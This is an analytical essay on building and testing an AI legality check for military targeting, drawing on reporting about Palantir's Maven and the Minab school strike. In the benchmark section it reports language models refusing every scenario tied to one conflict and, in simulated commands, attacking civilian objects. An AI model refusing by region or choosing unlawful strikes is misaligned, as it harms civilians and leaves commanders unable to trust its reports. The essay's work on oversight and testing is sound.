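The simplest part of the check compares the target's coordinates with the no-strike list. American staff already make this comparison, and software can do it almost instantly. It misses any protected place that nobody has entered, or that has moved, like the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It can also miss a listed place. If someone entered a large hospital as a single point at its main gate, a search within 100 metres of a target right beside the wards may not reach that point. The list should therefore hold the outlines of buildings. The check also lapses without warning when the local copy of the list stops updating, because the software keeps searching the old version and finds no conflict, so every result should show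 the date of the list.

A recent review date doesn't show that the intelligence is current, because an analyst can review a record without comparing it with a recent picture. According to Semafor's sources, people usually look over the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice an anomaly, they ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. But the software may detect a new wall that a busy reviewer would miss, so it would make more sense to run it on every target and send the changes to people. The Decoder also mentions the possibility of automatically comparing targets with public maps.

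Neither method would reliably catch a barracks that now shelters refugees but looks the same from above. If new images stop arriving, the software may compare an old picture with itself and report no change. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, so staff could easily overlook the loss of one.

Another part estimates civilian harm. Specialists made such an estimate before the Minab strike, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, a German account of Bloomberg's investigation. In its simplest form:

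expected civilian deaths = civilians present × chance that the weapon kills each of them

If 150 civilians are in a building and each has a 60% chance of being killed, the estimate is 90 deaths. If the record wrongly lists the building as a naval base, the estimator may enter zero civilians, and the estimate will be zero whatever the weapon. The estimate can also go out of date within hours, for example if planners move a strike from 3 am to 10 am and the software keeps the night-time figures. Any change of time, weapon or aiming point should cancel the old estimate.

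The check also has to apply the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and against whom a force may fight. Software can easily apply a rule such as "a general must approve any strike expected to kill more than five civilians". It applies a term like "hostile intent" less well, because the term requires judgement. This part of the check lapses when a commander tightens the rules and the software continues to apply the old version.

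Finally, a language model can read the whole file and reason about the law. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) says that Maven used Anthropic's model Claude to draft a legal justification for each strike. Drafting a justification is nearly the opposite of checking, because it starts from the conclusion that the strike is lawful. A check should ask the model for the strongest legal objection to the strike.

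The model behind a legality check can change without any sign on the operator's screen, because suppliers replace models. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that Sankar said in October the Pentagon had already made the replacement, with no operational impact. Sankar may be right, but a check that passed its tests with one model needs testing again with the next.

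### How language models score on the law of war

Models do well when they only have to recognise a rule. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested them on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Three language models drafted the questions, and people checked the answers against the documents. Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33%. The 20 models listed had average scores from 81.1% (Mistral 7B) to 95.4% (Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o). Many were small or old, so newer models may well do better.

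In one sample question, a strike would cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive in relation to the advantage and the force takes feasible precautions. This tests whether the model knows the rule of proportionality, but not whether it can judge if 15 casualties are excessive for this particular target, which a commander needs to know.

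Tests that require models to apply the law to a situation have produced lower scores. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on scenarios annotated by human rights professionals. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 34% to 58%, and their accuracy on individual tasks ranged from 2.5% to 77%. Human rights law differs from the law of war, and the questions differed in other ways too, so these results only hint at how models would perform on targeting files.

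*WARBENCH* (2026) comes closer, with 136 military scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest for compliance with the law of armed conflict, at 92.0%, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on portable equipment, scored 31.0%. Most violations were the two errors that a legality check mainly exists to prevent: disproportionate force (38%) and attacks on protected sites (27%).

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 act as commanders in 90 simulated crises. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. These figures are weak evidence of how well a model would work as a legality check, because a model that chooses targets badly might still be good at spotting someone else's bad choice.

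Even an accurate model would wrongly flag many targets as unlawful, because most proposed targets are probably lawful. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are unlawful, and the model is wrong about 5% of the lawful targets and 5% of the unlawful ones. It would flag nine or ten unlawful targets and about 50 lawful ones. Roughly five in six flags would be wrong, and commanders may start to override them all.

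Models also sometimes refuse to answer. The closed commercial models in WARBENCH refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet countries. Johns and colleagues found that phrases such as "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some refusals. A check could therefore stop working in one region or for one kind of target. If the software that processes the model's reply only searches it for an objection, it will treat a refusal as approval.

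ARMOR 2025 supplies the facts in its questions, so the model only has to apply the rule. The facts in a targeting file can be wrong, as they were at Minab, and better legal reasoning would not have corrected them.

### What Palantir built after Minab

Palantir's new tools are meant to check the facts behind a target. Berliner Zeitung reports that, after the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence and flag possible contradictions or reasons not to attack. In an interview reported by Asianet Newsable, Sankar described them as AI that "double checks more of the work outside the process that we own".

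Looking for reasons against a target is the right task for a check, but neither account reports what share of bad records the tools catch. Whether they would have caught the Minab record depends on which data they can access. The analyst's 2019 note was in a tool with no link to the target database. If there is still no link, the new functions cannot find a similar note, though they could still find a playground in a recent picture.

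The new tools may also increase reliance. Before Minab, some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence, and Bloomberg could not establish why. Staff now have a good reason to expect it, because the software re-examines every record. A planner who knows this has less reason to open the pictures, so an outage could do more harm than not having the tools did before.

### One target and three answers

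A legality check that reports only objections gives the same result for a target it has cleared as for one it could not examine. It should instead return "objection", "no objection", or "not checked, because [reason]".

In a hypothetical case, planners want to strike a walled building at 10 am that the database lists as a barracks. The five parts return these results.

| Part | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
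| No-strike list | No objection | No protected place within 300 metres, on a list updated this morning |
| Age of the intelligence | Not checked | The newest picture the software can reach is six years old |
| Civilian harm | Not checked | The estimate assumes that only soldiers use the building, and no recent picture supports this |
| Rules of engagement | No objection | The current version permits strikes on barracks |
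| Legal reasoning | No objection | A barracks is a lawful target, provided the record is right |

If any of the five parts returns an objection, the software reports "objection". If none does but at least one part did not run, it reports "not checked". It reports "no objection" only when all five parts have run and found nothing.

Here the officer sees "not checked, because the newest picture is six years old", so she knows to ask an analyst for a recent one. The new picture shows ambulances and a new public entrance, because the barracks has become a clinic. The analyst corrects the record, and the check now returns an objection.

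If the screen showed only objections, the officer would see the same empty field as for a target that had passed every part of the check, and she would probably approve the strike.

The cost of confusing the two answers grows with the number of targets. Suppose planners submit 5,000 targets, of which 50 are unlawful. The check runs on 4,000 of them and catches 90% of the unlawful ones. For the other 1,000, some part does not run. Leaving out false objections:

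| Answer | Targets | Unlawful targets among them | Share unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection | 36 | 36 | 100% |
| No objection | 3,964 | 4 | 0.1% |
| Not checked | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

If the last two answers look alike, staff see 4,964 targets without an objection, 14 of which are unlawful. Reviewing them all at half an hour each would take 2,482 hours. If the answers are separate, staff can review just the 1,000 unchecked targets, which include ten of the 14 unlawful ones, in 500 hours. The unchecked targets are probably riskier than the table assumes, because changes at a place with no recent pictures may have gone unnoticed.

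The screen should also start at "not checked" and change only when a fresh result arrives, so that a crashed program or a lost connection leaves the warning in place. A "no objection" should expire after a set time, or when anybody changes the plan. Each "not checked" should come with a specific reason. If it appears on a third of all targets with no explanation, staff will treat it as a nuisance, as the Therac-25 operators treated their machine's constant stops.

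### Mistakes that nobody reports back

A commander who approves an unlawful strike may get no prompt sign of the error, whereas a nurse who gives an overdose may see the patient react within minutes or hours. The target may be a distant building in enemy hands. Pictures taken afterwards show that the missile destroyed it, which looks like success whether it was a barracks or a clinic. The enemy's claims about dead civilians are easy to dismiss as propaganda.

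Minab was an exception. Officials in Washington concluded within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*, which summarises Bloomberg's report. But the missiles had hit a school full of children on a weekday, and the strike drew press attention worldwide. A strike on one misidentified house may never get that attention.

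A legality check can fail unnoticed for weeks if the force learns of unlawful strikes only when outsiders expose them. Suppose a check normally stops one unlawful strike a day, then fails. Outsiders expose one unlawful strike in ten, on average 30 days after it happens. The first strike they expose would occur around day 10 and become known around day 40, after the force has carried out about 40 unlawful strikes. Counting the check's objections would reveal the failure much sooner. If a check that normally produces one objection a day produces none for a week, someone should investigate.

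Forces could also look harder for their own errors. The law does not generally require an assessment after every attack. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the Pentagon also lacks a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would help only with errors that come to light.

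### The duty to take precautions

The main legal duty is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not launch an attack likely to cause excessive harm. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, they must cancel or suspend the attack. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it, though its Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions to verify targets.

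"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so a battery under fire has to do less than planners who have a week. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force cannot create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse. A commander who uses AI to approve 1,000 targets in the time once needed for 100 has chosen to leave less time for each.

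A "no objection" does not discharge this duty, because it is evidence only about the matters the software examined, and the law may require more. The American manual gives five examples of precautions, and comparing the target with no-strike lists is only one of them. The others are reviewing the reliability of the intelligence, re-examining previously approved targets at reasonable intervals, gathering more information (for instance, by observing the target), and confirming during the attack that the target is the intended one. A clear result from the software is a poor reason to skip looking at a recent picture if an analyst could do so in half an hour and nothing prevents it.

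The duty also covers choices that the check may not address. A building can be a lawful target at both 3 am and 10 am, but if 40 cleaners arrive at 8 am, the planners should consider attacking at night. The duty continues after approval, so if a drone operator sees children in the yard, the operator can no longer rely on the earlier result.

Forms filled in by people can give the same false comfort. Around three dozen people took part in the decisions that led to the Minab strike, according to Berliner Zeitung. The commander had to answer whether the intelligence and the precautions for civilians were sufficient, and the answers were yes. The UN mission that investigated the strike still considered the failure to update and verify the information worse than negligence. The mission is not a court, and the US government rejects its findings.

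A clear result still has some legal value, because the law judges commanders on the information available to them at the time. An officer who relied on a recently tested check, and knew which parts had run, has a much better defence than one who relied on an empty field.

### Does the law favour using the software or distrusting it?

Human Rights Watch argues that AI can weaken the judgement the law depends on. Deciding whether harm would be excessive requires a person with the time, training and information to weigh it. Automation bias leads people to accept the machine's answer, and the machine's errors may not show on the screen. The decision-maker then applies the law to information that may be wrong and that they cannot check. The organisation wants a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have adopted safeguards.

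That concern also applies to a check that can only object. Although such a check never proposes a target, its "no objection" can become the reason a strike goes ahead.

Megan Ezekannagha, a law student and artillery officer in the Texas Army National Guard, argues the opposite in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), though the views are her own and not the institute's. American rules require commanders to assess the available information in good faith. Software such as Maven changes what information is available by finding and sorting material that people could not get through in time. She therefore asks whether a commander who fails to understand or use a fielded tool has met that duty. She leaves the general question open but concludes that good faith requires commanders to learn how these systems work and integrate them into their procedures.

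Her argument does not require blind acceptance of the software's recommendations. She sees the greatest legal danger when a commander treats a recommendation as if it had already settled the question of proportionality. Her argument also concerns counterfire, or shooting back at enemy artillery, where the case for software is unusually strong because the target is military by nature and may move within minutes. When a building has been on a list for ten years, people have more time to look for themselves.

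The disagreement is partly about whether a given tool improves what the commander knows, and the evidence is mixed. Military Times cites Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Those figures date from 2024 or earlier, and CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that the AI reduced civilian harm. The fighting may have changed over the same period, so this does not show that the software caused harm either. Semafor, by contrast, argued that AI would probably not have made the error at Minab, because it could have found public information about the school.

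Good faith gives a commander a reason to use a tool that has passed a realistic test, but much less reason to use an untested one, because its output may not be reliable information. The three-answer design addresses part of Human Rights Watch's objection by showing when the check has not run. It doesn't help when the check runs and gives a wrong answer, which only testing can reveal.

### An acceptance test

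Before a force puts a legality check into service, it should test the software, the people who will use it, and the arrangements for outages. The times below are estimates for a hypothetical command that reviews 100 targets a day. A real command should replace them with its own.

To test the legality check, an analyst and a lawyer write 60 realistic files for unlawful targets and 100 for lawful ones. If the check catches all 60 unlawful targets, the result supports a claimed catch rate of at least 95%. Those 60 files should cover different causes: a hospital that has moved, a base that has become a school, a market that is empty at night and crowded by day, a rule of engagement that changed yesterday. The lawful files show how often the check wrongly flags a target. The testers should also rerun 20 lawful files with one part of the check disconnected, or with a model that refuses to answer,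 and confirm that the result is "not checked" with the correct reason.

All of this must happen on a training copy of the system, because a seeded target in the live system could enter a real strike plan. If the pair spend three hours on each unlawful file and one on each lawful file, the work takes 280 hours, or seven weeks. Running the files might take an afternoon. The force can rerun them whenever a supplier changes the model, though it should keep some files hidden from the developers.

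In an exercise modeled on the withdrawal test described earlier, reviewers work through a set of files while the check runs normally, is openly off, or silently fails. Each reviewer needs about half a day, or 160 hours in total for 40 reviewers and 480 for 120. The larger group gives a much more precise result. A separate group that has never used the check should review the same files.

Suppose this group misses 20% of the unlawful targets, regular users of the check miss 50% when it silently fails, and a working check stops 90% of the unlawful targets those users submit. By the break-even formula, the check must be working for at least two thirds of the unlawful targets submitted, or civilians would be safer without it.

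**A named owner for outages.** One person on every shift must have the authority to declare the check down and tell everyone who uses it. Ezekannagha likewise recommends naming people at each level of command to manage the system and monitor its updates. A dedicated post staffed around the clock needs at least five people working 40 hours a week, so giving the job to an officer already on watch takes fewer people. Every hour, a program can submit a known hospital to the check, by a route that cannot reach the strike plans, and confirm that it returns an objection. Similar probes can test the other parts. If reading the results takes five minutes each hour, the watch officers spend two hours a day on it in total.

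When a probe fails, the owner must suspend every strike approved since the last successful probe and have people review the targets. At half an hour per target, hourly probes would leave about four targets to review, or two hours of work. Weekly probes could leave 700 targets, or 350 hours of work, and the force would already have struck many of them.

When the AI legality check is down, an analyst should compare each target with a recent picture while a lawyer reads the file. If each takes half an hour, one target takes an hour of work, and 100 targets a day would occupy 13 people on eight-hour shifts. A command with two analysts and two lawyers can review only 32 a day, so the rule should limit strikes to that number until the check returns. Without a fixed limit, the same four people will probably face pressure to get through all 100. Troops under attack cannot wait for this review, so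 their commander may approve a strike on the best information available, but should record the reason, and somebody else should review the decision the next day.

The command should rehearse the rule in an unannounced night-shift exercise, which takes about eight hours. If the reviewers still approve 100 targets, they have skipped some of the checks.
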